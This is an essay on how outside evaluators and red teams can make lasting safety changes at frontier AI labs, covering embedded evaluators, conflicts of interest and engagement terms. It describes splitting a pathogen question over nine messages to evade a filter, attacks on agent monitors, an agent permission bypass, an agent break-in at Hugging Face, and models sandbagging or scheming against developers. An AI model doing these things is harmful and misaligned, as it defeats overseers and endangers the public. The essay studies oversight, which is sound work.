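# How outside auditors and red teams can start lasting changes in safety practice at AI labs

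## Auditors, red teams and what counts as a lasting change

External assessors examine how a company that builds advanced AI tests, trains and guards its systems. They work for nonprofit research groups, governments, or firms that the company pays. They look for weaknesses and report what they find, but whether the company works differently a year later depends mostly on its own staff.

Frontier AI labs, of which OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind are the best known, are companies that train general-purpose AI models at or near the limit of what anyone can currently build. They do much of their safety testing in-house, as Business Standard's *As AI scrutiny grows, tech companies strengthen internal safety evaluations* describes. Staff send a model harmful or misleading requests, check whether it refuses and, if it does, try to persuade it to comply. Outsiders have worked on this pre-release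 testing longer than on any other practice. They also try to change training oversight, meaning how closely staff watch what a model learns during training, and the safeguards around a finished model, such as filters on requests and answers or monitors for AI agents at work. Another practice they try to change is incident handling, which covers who investigates when something goes wrong, who hears about it, and what work stops in the meantime.

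Labs also set risk thresholds. These typically appear in a published frontier safety framework, a policy on which risks the lab tests for and what it will do when a model reaches a set level of capability. According to the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, once a model crosses a threshold, the developer has to apply mitigations, test whether they work, and judge whether the remaining risk is acceptable before it continues training or releases the model. Outsiders may dispute any of those steps, including the final judgment.

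### What the outsiders do

Auditors, evaluators and assessors do different jobs, although news reports use the terms almost interchangeably. Some of these jobs affect a lab's habits much more than others.

In an independent evaluation, an outside team uses its own methods to reach its own conclusion about what a model can do or tends to do. METR, a nonprofit that accepts no payment for its evaluations, has evaluated OpenAI and Anthropic models this way since GPT-4. When METR (2026) evaluated OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in June, OpenAI supplied the final model, a "railfree" variant (presumably one without its guardrails) and the raw chain of thought, the reasoning a model writes out before it answers. Testers ask for unguarded variants to see what a model could do for someone who got past the safeguards. Two government bodies, the UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI) and the US Center for AI Standards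 and Innovation (US CAISI), also test models before release. OpenAI's *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025) lists a virology test from the biosecurity nonprofit SecureBio among its independent evaluations.

In a methodology review, the lab runs the experiments and outside assessors check the reasoning. OpenAI used one in 2025 for gpt-oss, a model whose parameters anyone can download. Because a malicious user might train the model further until it became dangerous, OpenAI did this itself to see how bad the worst case was. Few organisations outside the big labs have the equipment to repeat such an experiment, so OpenAI shared its methods and results with outside assessors over several weeks and asked for recommendations.

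In May 2026, METR reviewed the section of an Anthropic risk report on AI speeding up AI research and concluded that the report did not adequately support its conclusion (METR, 2026). Anthropic had relied on a survey about model use, and METR objected to the survey's sample size, framing and coarse questions. SecureBio is now doing a similar review of the chemical and biological weapons chapter of Anthropic's August report, according to NDTV's *Anthropic Grants Outside Evaluator METR Employee-Level Access In AI Safety Push*.

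A red team is a group that attacks a system or safeguard, with permission, to find its weaknesses. In October 2026 METR published the results of a red-team exercise on the system OpenAI uses to catch its own AI agents misbehaving. One METR employee and one from Redwood Research, another safety nonprofit, attacked the system for three weeks and found several new vulnerabilities. OpenAI distinguishes red teaming, which tries to break something in particular, from a milder exercise it calls expert probing, in which specialists try a model on realistic tasks and fill in surveys about how much help it would give a novice.

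An external auditor checks a lab's claims or practices against a standard and reports the result. This arrangement is familiar in accounting but the least developed one in AI, because the field has hardly any standards. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) addresses the subject and has contributors from more than two dozen institutions, including METR, Apollo Research and the product-testing company UL Solutions. In late September the heads of six large technology companies signed a White House document that promised work with "an independent external auditor or evaluator". NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (2026) points out that auditors and evaluators still have no uniform set of rules to apply. For now the nearest substitute is to check a lab against its own published commitments.

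Incident investigations start from a failure. METR investigated the break-in at the AI platform Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents in July 2026, and has since begun looking into incidents at Anthropic. Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue* summarises METR's proposed method, which is to read the transcripts, interview employees and study the training conditions that might have encouraged the behaviour. Studying those conditions can lead an investigator from a single incident to the way a lab sets up its training.

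An embedded evaluator is an outside assessor who works inside the lab for a period, with access close to an employee's. Embedding is a position more than a method, since someone with a desk at the lab can run tests, review arguments, attack safeguards or check commitments from there. Six METR staff took up such places at Anthropic in October 2026. At OpenAI, a team from Apollo Research, which studies whether AI models covertly work against their developers, began a narrower version in November. (Both rest on access agreements that the labs and the evaluators negotiated through the autumn.)

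A lab learns about one model from an evaluation, and the results go out of date when the next model arrives. Reviews, audits and incident investigations can expose a weakness in how the lab works, which would also affect the next model. A lab could learn either kind of thing from a red team's report, depending on whether it treats a vulnerability as a flaw in that model alone or as a sign that nobody had been checking.

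### From a finding to an institutionalised practice

Suppose a lab's chatbot has a filter that blocks requests for help with growing dangerous pathogens. A red team tests the filter for two weeks and notices that it reads each message separately, so it passes a question spread over nine harmless-looking messages. The team gets a usable answer in 14 of 20 attempts and sends the lab its transcripts, the count and instructions for repeating the attack. This is a **finding**, a specific weakness that outsiders report with the evidence for it.

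Within a week an engineer changes the filter so that it reads the whole conversation. This is a **fix**, a one-off repair of a single finding. It does some good, because the attack now fails every time, but it applies to only one filter on one model. If the lab swaps in a cheaper filter next spring, nobody will have a reason to remember the nine-message attack.

The engineer expects this, so she adds the attack and sixty variations to an automated test suite and runs it against every new version of the model. The lab now has a **safety practice**, something it does repeatedly to reduce risk, but it depends on one person's conscientiousness. In the autumn she moves to another team. Somebody changes the chat format, half the tests crash, and the colleague who notices is too busy with a launch to fix them. The practice has lapsed, meaning that the lab has stopped carrying it out as agreed, although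 no one decided to drop it.

In a better version, the lab's release procedure requires every model to pass the suite. A named team is responsible for the suite and has a budget for computing time and for new attacks, since old ones become less effective. A manager who wants to launch without a pass must get a senior colleague to sign for the exception. The tests still run if the engineer leaves. They are now an **institutionalised practice**, which means they have become part of normal work and no longer depend on particular people. Institutionalisation is the process by which a practice reaches that state.

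If the red team had offered to maintain and run the suite itself, the tests would probably have been better, at least at first, but they would have stopped when its contract ended. An outsider in that position is a sole implementer, someone whose departure ends the practice. A lab can also undermine a practice while keeping every rule in place. For example, staff under pressure might "pass" the suite by deleting the tests that fail. Researchers who study organisations use the term decoupling for cases where an organisation adopts a practice on paper but daily work goes on as before. Outsiders can find it hard to tell a decoupled practice from a real one, since both have a written procedure and an owner.

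Patricia Paskov of the AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute described to NPR a cycle of testing, fixes and more testing before a company decides on a release. A lab that starts from nothing each time can complete this cycle for every model and still only fix individual models. The gpt-oss review went a little further. OpenAI says that the assessors' feedback changed its procedure for the worst-case experiment, and it published which recommendations it adopted and why it declined the others. This is good evidence that the method changed on one project. To show that the change had become a practice, OpenAI would need to run a second project the same way without the assessors pushing for it.

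### Fresh eyes, no authority, and a date of departure

Outsiders are useful to a lab because they do not share its assumptions. OpenAI cites protection against "self-confirmation" as a reason for inviting them. Outsiders can also build skills that a lab has little commercial reason to develop. Apollo Research makes this argument about detecting scheming, where a model pursues hidden aims. It says developers know far more about their own training runs than any third party could learn, but an outside group can gather specialists in scheming and spread their work over several labs. Readers also have more reason to believe a reassuring report from people who do not work for the company.

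None of this gives outsiders power to change what the lab does. METR could publish its view that Anthropic's survey was weak evidence, but it could not make Anthropic run a better one. Labs also choose who assesses them. Some experts told Reuters, in *Behind AI industry’s call for independent reviews*, that without agreed standards or legislation, the companies could dictate how anyone examines their systems. So outsiders who want to change a practice need an insider partner, a lab employee who works with them and takes responsibility for the change. If the outsiders have been running any part of the practice themselves, they also need a handover, a staged transfer to lab staff, before they leave.

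Outsiders who see only the finished model are badly placed to get either, partly because they arrive too late. According to miclchen's *Pre-Deployment Safety Testing Timelines for Frontier AI Models*, UK AISI received an early snapshot of Claude Sonnet 4.5 seven days before Anthropic launched it on 29 September 2025, and had three working days with Claude Opus 4.6 in February 2026. Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues (2026) likewise complain in *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* that evaluators often get little time, limited access to the model and limited information about it. Three days is enough for a lab to adjust a filter or add a warning to its documentation, but not to reconsider how it trained the model, and the people who could have trained it differently have probably moved on to the next one.

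The finished model also reveals little about how the lab made it. A tester who sees good behaviour cannot tell whether training rewarded cheating along the way, or whether somebody ignored a warning. The good behaviour may not even be typical. Some models underperform on purpose when they detect a test, which researchers call sandbagging, and OpenAI says that assessors may be able to spot it only by reading the chain of thought. Alex Mallen of Redwood Research told NPR that it is very hard to generalise results far beyond the particular settings of the test. Labs also use models internally before they release them, so release tests come too late to catch some of the risk. Before its renaming in February 2025, UK AISI was already arguing for tests at intervals across a model's whole life, for example whenever a model in training overtook the previous best, or when a developer gave a released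 model new tools.

Embedding goes further than more frequent testing because it puts outside evaluators near the work. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, proposed it in September 2026. He was alarmed that AI was speeding up the development of more AI, and that the Hugging Face incident had shown what a swarm of agents might do unasked. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, called on every frontier company to give outside evaluators continuing, employee-like access, so that they could verify that the company was keeping its safety commitments, report incidents, and assess "not just completed AI models but training pipelines and processes". He cited the supervisors whom regulators sometimes place inside banks. Clubic's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s’installent chez Anthropic* reports the reasoning that a large bank knows its own risks better than any outside observer, so the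 observer has to work inside it. Anthropic concedes that the comparison is imperfect. One difference is that bank supervisors have legal authority, while METR's staff are at Anthropic by invitation. By November, Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, was proposing that legislation require embedded evaluators.

For outsiders who hope to change a lab's practices, the greatest benefit of working inside the lab may be access to its employees. Employees "help you find your blind spots", Sydney Von Arx, founder of the safety research group Nightingale, said in Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026). She complained that only two of OpenAI's four new assessors seemed to have permission to talk to staff. Employees are also the candidates to run any practice that comes out of the visit. They will need to be ready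 fairly soon, because Apollo's team of six will be at OpenAI for only four months, according to Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*.

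## How the work is divided between outsiders and insiders

In four months, Apollo's team at OpenAI could find a weakness, design a better check, build it and run it a few times. Outsiders probably should not do all of this, because OpenAI's staff learn little from work that somebody else does for them and will have to continue alone in the spring. Researchers who study organisations were working on this problem long before AI labs existed. Some asked what outsiders and insiders can each find out about an organisation. Others, mostly consultants, asked how much of a client's work a helper should do.

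### What visitors and members can each find out

Evered and Louis (1981), in *Alternative Perspectives in the Organizational Sciences*, start from their own experience of changing jobs. They had trained as detached observers of organisations, but as newcomers they learned how to get work done and what to avoid by watching, listening and trial and error, without forming hypotheses or using statistics. They also noticed things that long-serving staff no longer noticed. From this experience they distinguished two ways of learning about an organisation.

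In inquiry from the outside, the researcher keeps her distance, chooses her categories beforehand, measures, and looks for statements that hold in many organisations. In inquiry from the inside, she becomes part of the organisation, lets the important categories emerge, and learns enough about the place to act in it. The outsider may see only what she set out to find, and she tends to miss people's motives, their own view of what they are doing, and the history behind it. The insider knows these things but often cannot state them precisely enough for anyone else to check, and her own purposes may distort what she knows.

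Most model evaluations are outside inquiries. METR can give the same tasks to models from several labs and compare the results. But it can't learn from those tasks that, for example, one of a lab's monitors has raised so many false alarms that the staff on duty close its alerts unread. An employee would know this within a week or two, but by then might be ignoring the alerts too.

An embedded evaluator falls somewhere between an outsider and an insider. Evered and Louis rank researchers by how immersed they are in an organisation, from the organisational actor, through the participant observer, to the theorist who builds models at a desk. They count commitment as well as physical presence. An employee has to survive in the organisation, whereas a visiting researcher has a career elsewhere, so a METR evaluator with a badge and a desk at Anthropic is still largely an outsider. She will not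 have to live with a new practice that ruins everyone's release schedule. This protects her judgment of the lab, but it is also a reason not to leave the design of the practice to her. She will probably also stop noticing what long-time staff overlook, if newcomers notice such things only while they are new.

Evered and Louis suggest that researchers alternate between working inside an organization to form ideas and working outside it to test them. Because they are writing about research, they divide only the work of diagnosis. Insiders in their account already act, since employees investigate in order to do their jobs, while outsiders' results go to other researchers. Evered and Louis don't say who should decide on a change or who should be responsible for it.

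Louis took the idea further with Jean Bartunek in a short book, *Insider/outsider team research* (1996), about teams that include both insiders and outsiders. In such a team, members of the workplace help choose the questions, gather the evidence and interpret it. The outsiders come and go and keep some distance. *Mirror, Mirror Outside My Wall*, a later paper that draws on the book, compares them to a mirror in which insiders can examine their own habits of thought. The whole team shares the diagnosis and findings, but the insiders make the decisions about the workplace and do the work of changing it, because they will still be there afterwards.

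OpenAI's arrangement with Apollo stops short of this. OpenAI promised its assessors discussions with the researchers and engineers responsible for the work, according to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*. Its description of Apollo's role, which Mowshowitz quotes, lists "researchers who can provide context" along with data and computing power. Staff who provide context are informants, and would become team members only if they read the training records with Apollo and argued about what the records meant. Both organisations have a good reason not to go further. Bartunek and Louis wrote about research, where neither side passes judgment on the other. An assessor does judge the lab, and if the lab's employees help write the verdict, readers can no longer take it as independent. A joint team is better suited to looking for causes and remedies than to reaching a verdict.

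*Insider action research doctorates* (Coghlan, 2006) discusses executives who research their own organisations for a doctorate, without relying on an outsider. The same person investigates, acts on the results and lives with them, although her superiors may still decide how much she can change. Coghlan groups the difficulties under preunderstanding, role duality and organisational politics. Preunderstanding is what the researcher knows before she starts. It helps a lab's safety engineer decide where to look, but it may also stop her from asking why her team treats certain warnings as normal. Role duality means that she is both a researcher and an employee, and these roles conflict if she is investigating a filter that her own team has to launch this week. Organisational politics also affects her work, because the manager who wants the launch writes her performance review.

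*Messy, Iterative Groping in the Swampy Lowlands* (Coghlan, 2013) presents insiders as change agents who can produce knowledge that both scholars and practitioners can use. An outsider can make things easier for an engineer inside the lab by asking naive questions and signing the uncomfortable report, but the engineer still has to make the change.

### Expert, doctor or partner

Edgar Schein, an MIT psychologist who advised companies for decades, learned the limits of outside advice from an early failure. In 1965 a young technology company asked him to make its top managers more effective as a team. They interrupted one another, shouted and traded blame, and he told them so. As he recalls in MIT Sloan Management Review's *A General Philosophy of Helping*, they thanked him, expressed some shame, and carried on as before for months. Eventually he understood that they were arguing about which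 products would work in an industry where nobody knew, and that they believed an idea had to survive an argument before anyone could trust it. He stopped criticising their manners. Instead, he sometimes restated an idea when someone cut it off, and he wrote ideas the group was about to lose on a flipchart. The managers told him that he was now really helping.

Schein distinguished three models of helping. In the expert model, the client has already diagnosed the problem, the consultant supplies the information or service requested, and the client decides what to do with it. A lab uses the expert model when it asks biosecurity specialists to test a new AI system for virology knowledge. This works if the client has identified the right problem, described it properly, chosen someone who has the answer, and thought about the consequences of asking. Often one of these conditions fails. For example,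 a better virology test will not help a lab whose real problem is that managers overrule bad test results.

In the doctor model, the consultant both diagnoses the problem and prescribes a cure. Incident investigations and most audits work this way. For this to work, the client must send the consultant to the right part of the organisation, and the people there must speak frankly. Schein had met grateful clients who exaggerated their problems and resentful ones who denied them. The diagnosis must also be correct, the client must believe it and follow the prescription, and the cure must last after the consultant leaves. Schein knew how frustrating it is when clients file the report away, subvert the advice, or "revert to their disease the minute we leave".

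Schein thought that the expert and doctor models both encourage the client to hand over the problem, wait passively for recommendations and keep a distance from them when they arrive. He preferred to begin with process consultation, in which client and consultant diagnose the problem together, but the client still owns it, decides what to do and acts. The consultant asks what is happening, then why, then what the client has tried, and offers his own ideas late and as alternatives. The client also learns how to diagnose the next problem without him. Schein (1995), in *Process Consultation, Action Research, and Clinical Inquiry*, adds that the two should jointly own every intervention. A client who does not understand an intervention depends on the consultant, learns little and has somebody to blame if it fails.

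His example is a staff survey. Senior managers usually see the results first and pass them down, and employees wait for management to solve everything. Schein would return each unit's results to that unit first. Its members check that the consultant has understood them, and then sort their complaints into those they can tackle themselves and those that need somebody higher up. Top managers wait longer for their data, but people lower down start on the problems sooner. Investigators of an incident at an AI lab could do something similar with the training team involved, provided they have secured the evidence first. (With a morale survey, nobody has to worry about deleted logs.)

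All this rests mainly on Schein's own practice over some thirty years. *Information asymmetry in process consultation* (2015) revisited his approach using 13 interventions by four senior consultants, and considered how the parties behave when one knows things the other does not. Such cases make a division of work easier to picture, but without a comparison group they can't show whether it gets better results than another would.

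Process consultants and outside evaluators also have different purposes. A process consultant serves the client's needs and should turn away clients whose goals he cannot accept. METR and Apollo come to a lab with their own aims and publish for outside readers. Schein contrasts his approach with the early action research of the psychologist Kurt Lewin, who wanted particular changes and found that people became more committed to a change when they took part in the research. Outside evaluators who hope to change a lab are in Lewin's position. They can ask Schein's questions and leave the choice of remedy to the lab, but they would mislead the lab if they presented themselves as neutral helpers.

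### If the outsiders do everything themselves

Suppose that the red team in the earlier example, which beat a filter by spreading a dangerous question over nine messages, wrote the new filter itself instead of sending a report, then installed it and tested it before every release. The lab would get a good filter quickly, and its engineers could get on with other work. But the red team would be the sole implementer, and only the people who made the filter could say how well it works.

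Accountants call this a self-review threat, meaning that auditors lose independence when they judge their own work. A firm that designs a company's accounting system and then audits the figures from it would have to report its own errors. After Enron collapsed, the US Congress passed the Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002, which bars an audit firm from selling bookkeeping, the design of financial information systems, valuations, internal audit, management and certain other services to a company while auditing its accounts. The auditor may still provide some services, including most tax advice, if the company's audit committee approves them beforehand. The company can buy the banned services from a different firm.

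The problem can arise even when the red team is honest. If its members were thinking of split-up questions when they wrote the filter, they will probably think of them again when they test it, while somebody else might think to ask in Hungarian. A red team that only reported the hole can repeat its attack after the lab's repair without reviewing its own work.

It is unclear how much AI evaluators should borrow from accounting. The Act shows where legislators drew a line, but it is weaker evidence that the line improved audits. Accounting also has enough large firms for a company to use one as auditor and another as consultant, whereas only a handful of bodies have both the skill to evaluate frontier models and the trust of the labs that build them. Barring anyone who had ever helped a lab from judging it might leave no evaluators. A more workable rule would bar evaluators only from judging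 systems they helped to build or repair.

Apollo may already need such a rule. In 2026 it attacked the monitor that decides whether Anthropic's coding agents may take their next action, and then Codex auto-review, part of OpenAI's coding product. It has since been helping OpenAI fix the vulnerabilities, according to Apollo Research's *AI Agent Monitoring*. Apollo also sells its own monitor, Watcher, which blocks dangerous actions by coding agents and works with both labs' products. By Apollo's own figures, in *Announcing Watcher Live*, Watcher catches 93% of severe failures and raises false alarms on under 1% of harmless actions.

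Apollo's new assignment includes assessing whether OpenAI's safeguards would detect a model that was working against the company. If those safeguards include the repaired monitor, Apollo will partly be judging its own work. Its past research raises a milder version of the same concern. OpenAI's *Detecting and reducing scheming in AI models* announced a renewed partnership with Apollo and listed better monitoring for scheming and new kinds of training against it among OpenAI's next steps. One of the claims Apollo will now assess is that training did not encourage models to subvert their developers.

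Watcher adds a commercial conflict of interest, since a poor verdict on the labs' built-in monitors would make a separate monitor more attractive. There is no public evidence that Apollo has skewed a result for any of these reasons, and people who build monitors are probably better at breaking them. When Apollo became a public benefit corporation (a business with a stated social purpose), it put the product under a separate team and reserved board seats for directors independent of the company and its funders (Apollo Research, 2026). Apollo Research's *Our Norms on Security, Science Communication and Conflicts of Interest* (2025) rules out fees that depend on the outcome and investment from organisations it evaluates, and keeps staff with a financial interest out of the evaluation. These rules are mostly about money, and none that Apollo has published covers an evaluator who helped to repair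 the system under examination.

Similar questions could come up at Anthropic, which according to Reuters named Faculty as its first embedded evaluator. Faculty belongs to Accenture, a consulting company whose main business is carrying out projects for clients.

Even an outsider without conflicts may not know the workplace well enough to redesign it. Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) reports that two METR employees and a researcher from another nonprofit, investigating the Hugging Face break-in, at first had two days on site at OpenAI, which further invitations extended to six. The three had so much material that they delegated much of the analysis to AI agents, whose judgment they rated well below that of human researchers. One of them, Ryan Greenblatt, complained that the agents' output was often wrong, overconfident or missing key details.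 Six days on site and unreliable summaries may be enough to establish what went wrong, but they are a poor basis for telling a lab how to organise its response next time, which requires knowing who answers an alarm at night and whose objections people take seriously.

Longer visits help outsiders, as does hearing staff talk among themselves, but Sydney Von Arx told Boise State Public Radio that none of OpenAI's four assessors can read its internal Slack messages. Outsiders who build for several labs can also repeat the same mistake at each one. ITPro has traced incidents at Meta, OpenAI and Anthropic to misconfigurations by a single testing firm, Irregular. Lab engineers misconfigure things too, but their mistakes usually stay within their own lab.

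Labs can also become too dependent on outsiders. Schein admitted that a client's relapse benefits the consultant in one way, because it brings more work. Yet if the client relies on them too much, he wrote, consultants turn into "de facto managers wearing consultant hats". Some reliance is reasonable. Labs rent computing power for years without much danger, since the supplier wants to be paid and could be replaced. A red team on a short visit doesn't offer the same continuity. Even a permanent contractor leaves a gap if no employee understands the tests well enough to notice that the attacks are out of date. And when a manager eventually proposes cutting the budget, an employee who relies on the tests can defend them without seeming to be selling something, as the contractor would.

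Dependence is therefore the most direct objection to making outsiders the sole implementers. The lab can address the self-review threat by hiring a second body to judge the filter, and it can make up for the outsiders' lack of local knowledge by pairing them with its own engineers. But it can end its dependence only if its own employees learn to run the tests, and then the outsiders are no longer the sole implementers.

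### What outsiders can do that insiders cannot

A rule that outsiders may only advise would limit what a lab could get from skills that it has little reason to develop itself, such as Apollo's skill in detecting scheming. A lab can also agree with advice and do nothing about it, as Schein's managers did for months. Schein's guidelines told consultants to start with questions, but also not to withhold expertise that the client really needs. Once the managers began to redesign their meetings, he saw that he knew more about meetings than they did, and he made recommendations. Cash and Minter, who were working managers as well as consultants, object in *Consulting Approaches* to making process consultation the general rule. They thought that the doctor model and process consultation each suited some situations. By that reasoning, Apollo was right to help repair Codex auto-review, as long as somebody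 else tests the repairs.

Goodfire's work at OpenAI is the clearest case of outsiders lending a skill. Goodfire specialises in interpretability, the attempt to work out from a neural network's internal computations why it behaves as it does. Its researchers will work inside OpenAI, using Goodfire's platform to watch training runs and trace unwanted behaviour to its causes. The hope is to catch problems that ordinary monitoring misses, according to *OpenAI 与 Goodfire 达成 AI 安全合作，此前曾探讨超 50 亿美元收购*, from the Chinese technology site IT之家. OpenAI says the results are mainly for its own researchers, who will use them to improve safety. Goodfire will publish some of what it learns.

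Mowshowitz remarks that this looks a lot like contract work, and he seems to be right. Goodfire makes the diagnosis, using a tool that few others have, and OpenAI's researchers decide on the changes and make them. This is a sensible division of labour, but OpenAI should not count Goodfire's work as an independent check. It lists Goodfire as one of four independent assessors, alongside METR, and a reader could easily think the two have the same role.

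Goodfire's commercial ties also suggest that it is better placed to be a supplier than an auditor. Anthropic invested in its $50 million funding round of April 2025, according to Silicon Valley Daily's *Goodfire Lands $50 Million Series A* (2025). IT之家, citing The Information, says that OpenAI discussed buying the company this year for more than $5 billion, but that Goodfire's managers saw more long-term value in staying independent and selling to several labs. An auditor could hardly work while one lab owned part of it and a rival discussed buying all of it. Goodfire's wish to sell to several labs eases the worry about relying on an outside supplier, because it gives the company a reason to maintain the platform after its researchers leave OpenAI's offices. A purchase would have removed that reliance by turning the outsiders into employees, but it would also have ended any claim to independence.

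Suppose Goodfire's instruments detect signs of deception in a model, and OpenAI's researchers adjust the training until the signs no longer appear. The model may have stopped deceiving anyone, or the training may have changed the deception into a form the instruments miss. Goodfire cannot tell which with the same instruments, so someone has to test the model by other methods, preferably someone who took no part in the adjustments.

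### Who should lead each task

It makes sense to choose the verifier first, because whoever verifies has to stay out of designing and building. METR's and Goodfire's engagements at OpenAI could already work as a pair. METR is to look for misaligned behaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run (the stage of training in which a model learns from rewards). If Goodfire helps to debug the same run, one outside body will have worked on the training and another will judge the result. Sometimes one outside body is enough. OpenAI's staff built the company's alignment tests, and Transluce, the fourth assessor, will look for gaps in them. Apollo Research has likewise proposed that third parties either assess training runs themselves or verify the developer's claims about them.

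A second outside body needs its own access to secrets and takes up more of the engineers' time. It may also be hard to find, especially if labs bar evaluators from working at two labs at once, which Reuters says has come up in negotiations. When the lab's own engineers make a small repair, the red team that found the hole can check it by trying its attack again. The division of work below is for larger changes, those the lab intends to keep as a practice, such as a set of attacks that every model must withstand before release.

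| Task | Who should lead | What the other side does | Why | When to use two outside bodies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Diagnose | Outsiders | Lab staff explain the history, correct misreadings and point out what the outsiders have missed | Outsiders notice what staff have stopped noticing, but need help to interpret it | When the first body helped to design the system or sells a competing product |
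| Design | Lab staff | Outsiders contribute attacks, methods and alternatives | Staff know what will fit the lab's routine, and they will have to live with it | When the outsiders' advice settles the design, another body should verify it |
| Build | Lab staff, or an outside specialist if the lab lacks the skill | The specialist works alongside lab engineers who learn to maintain the result | Employees can repair and adapt what they helped to build | Whenever a specialist builds a substantial part |
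| Run | A named team at the lab | Outsiders may help with the early rounds and then withdraw | The practice has to continue after the outsiders leave | Rarely, because a second outside operator would only add another dependence |
| Verify | An outside body that neither designed nor built the practice | Lab staff supply records and answer questions, but do not write the verdict | People tend to overlook the same things when they test their own work as when they built it | Whenever the outsiders who made the diagnosis went on to design, build or repair |

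## Agreeing the terms of the engagement

The two sides need to settle who does what before the outsiders arrive. After that, the outsiders have little to bargain with, because the lab controls the systems, the staff and access to the building. There is also no standard contract to copy. Anthropic acknowledged in *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026) that there were no standards yet for what embedded evaluators should see or how they should report it. Each lab has therefore negotiated its own terms, and much of the bargaining in the autumn of 2026 was over what outsiders could publish. Neither side has disclosed much about what the lab must do with a finding.

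### What evaluators used to sign

In November 2025 OpenAI published excerpts from its contracts with the outside groups that tested its models before release. Under one contract, an evaluator could publish its results only for non-commercial purposes and with OpenAI's written approval. Confidential information included anything an unreleased model produced, the evaluator's own work, and the terms of the contract. So if a red team reported a flaw in a filter and OpenAI didn't fix it, the red team could not warn anyone without permission, or tell readers what terms it had agreed to.

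In practice OpenAI was more generous than these clauses suggest. It said it reviewed reports for confidentiality and accuracy, and METR, Apollo and Irregular all published work after such a review. The terms in another excerpt let researchers publish academic results from models already on general release, and ended most confidentiality obligations after two years. But labs release several generations of models in that time. An evaluator who needs a lab's approval to publish will also hesitate to write that the lab did nothing.

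In September 2026 both labs promised evaluators more freedom to publish. Amodei wrote that evaluators should publish their key findings "without editorial control", and within days OpenAI promised "editorial independence". But on 5 October, according to people who spoke to Reuters, both companies were still asking for strict control over publication because they feared that evaluators would leak trade secrets or take them to a rival. By 8 October Anthropic seemed to be relenting with some evaluators. The two labs later announced rather different arrangements.

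### Anthropic's tiers and OpenAI's separate agreements

On 15 October Anthropic announced that it would sort evaluators into three tiers. Those in the lowest tier investigate narrow questions and need Anthropic's approval to publish. SecureBio is now in this tier, and NDTV reports that Anthropic will consider giving it more access and wider publication rights after its current review. Evaluators in the middle tier receive more information and publish without approval, although Anthropic may remove some details. Those in the top tier also get access close to an employee's. Only METR has reached the top tier, according to Infobae's *Anthropic concede a una ONG acceso de empleado* (2026), and METR's team had already reviewed several of Anthropic's risk reports over the previous year.

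The lower tiers are a kind of probation. Anthropic told Reuters that it keeps the right to comment on and approve reports from new evaluators while they learn how its models operate and the two sides build a working relationship. This is reasonable because newcomers may misread what they see. But evaluators who hope to reach a higher tier have a reason to criticize the lab less. Rumman Chowdhury, a former US science envoy for AI, told Reuters that evaluators with privileged access know "it comes at a cost", whether or not anyone tells them so.

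OpenAI announced its agreements on 16 November, and presented them partly as a way to keep its promises under the White House Accord, as ITPro reports. It divided the work by subject among Apollo, Goodfire, METR and Transluce, and has a preliminary agreement for METR to assess the monitors that watch its models as well. Apollo's agreement is the easiest to examine, because Apollo has described its terms in public. Mowshowitz quotes the four claims that Apollo will assess, in which "subversion" means covert work against the developer:

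- Training did not give models an incentive for subversion.
- Strong evaluations and red teaming do not bring out subversion.
- Models have not attempted subversion during internal use.
- OpenAI could detect the reasoning behind subversion.

Apollo will publish one report on incentives in training and another on evaluations, internal use and detectability. Each will include the questions Apollo could not assess.

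Mowshowitz welcomed the choice of assessors but concluded that the agreements fall short of the "employee-like access" that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had promised in September. Lama Ahmad, who leads OpenAI's work on outside assurance, wrote that the assessors were getting deep access to the tools and models that matter most for the claims they are checking. Both could be right, because an assessor can have all the evidence needed to judge four claims without being able to follow a suspicion into somebody else's project, as an employee can.

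### Scope and access to systems

Because Apollo's scope is narrow, OpenAI can prepare the data in advance, Apollo will know when it has finished, and it will be clear who should act if a claim proves false. The people who design the training should respond if Apollo finds that training rewarded subversion, and whoever runs the monitors should respond if subversive reasoning escapes detection. METR has a broader scope at Anthropic, where it can report on the company's risks, incidents and practices. It can therefore investigate problems nobody anticipated, but it could also produce a long report that no particular team feels obliged to answer.

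METR's alignment assessment at OpenAI will be a compromise. OpenAI chose its largest training run for the assessment, and METR will decide what to look for in it. OpenAI's choice matters less than it might, because a lab that wanted an easy verdict would be unlikely to offer that run.

If outsiders want to change a lab's practice, the scope of the engagement has to include that practice. An evaluator contracted to test one model will probably leave once it has tested that model. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* assessed companies instead of individual models, and METR designed the exercise to be repeated periodically, whether or not a release was planned. This kind of scope lets evaluators check whether a lab still runs the test it promised last time.

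Outsiders should also be free to report problems they weren't looking for. METR and Redwood went to OpenAI in July to attack its monitoring system. According to CNA's *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI's AI monitoring system in pilot review*, they also noticed a possible way for Codex agents to bypass security restrictions and act with their users' full permissions. A contract that covered only the monitor might have kept this finding out of the report.

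The two labs also start from opposite assumptions about access to systems. METR's staff at Anthropic see roughly what the company's risk assessors see, apart from customer data, legally privileged material and model architecture. Anthropic withholds the architecture because evaluators may also work for other companies, though Clubic reports that the company will generally try to share such details after an internal check if the stakes justify it. Anthropic also requires METR's embedded team to keep its work from other METR researchers, even those who collaborate with Anthropic on other projects.

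According to UA.News' *OpenAI to embed six Apollo researchers to assess AI safety*, OpenAI gives Apollo the access it needs to assess the agreed claims, but only for particular models and periods. That access is still broad. Apollo can see the relevant code and datasets, along with records of reinforcement learning that include the available reasoning and rewards, and it can question partly trained versions of a model. OpenAI may withhold information if sharing it would be technically infeasible, insecure or a threat to its intellectual property, but it has promised not to withhold anything merely because it looks bad.

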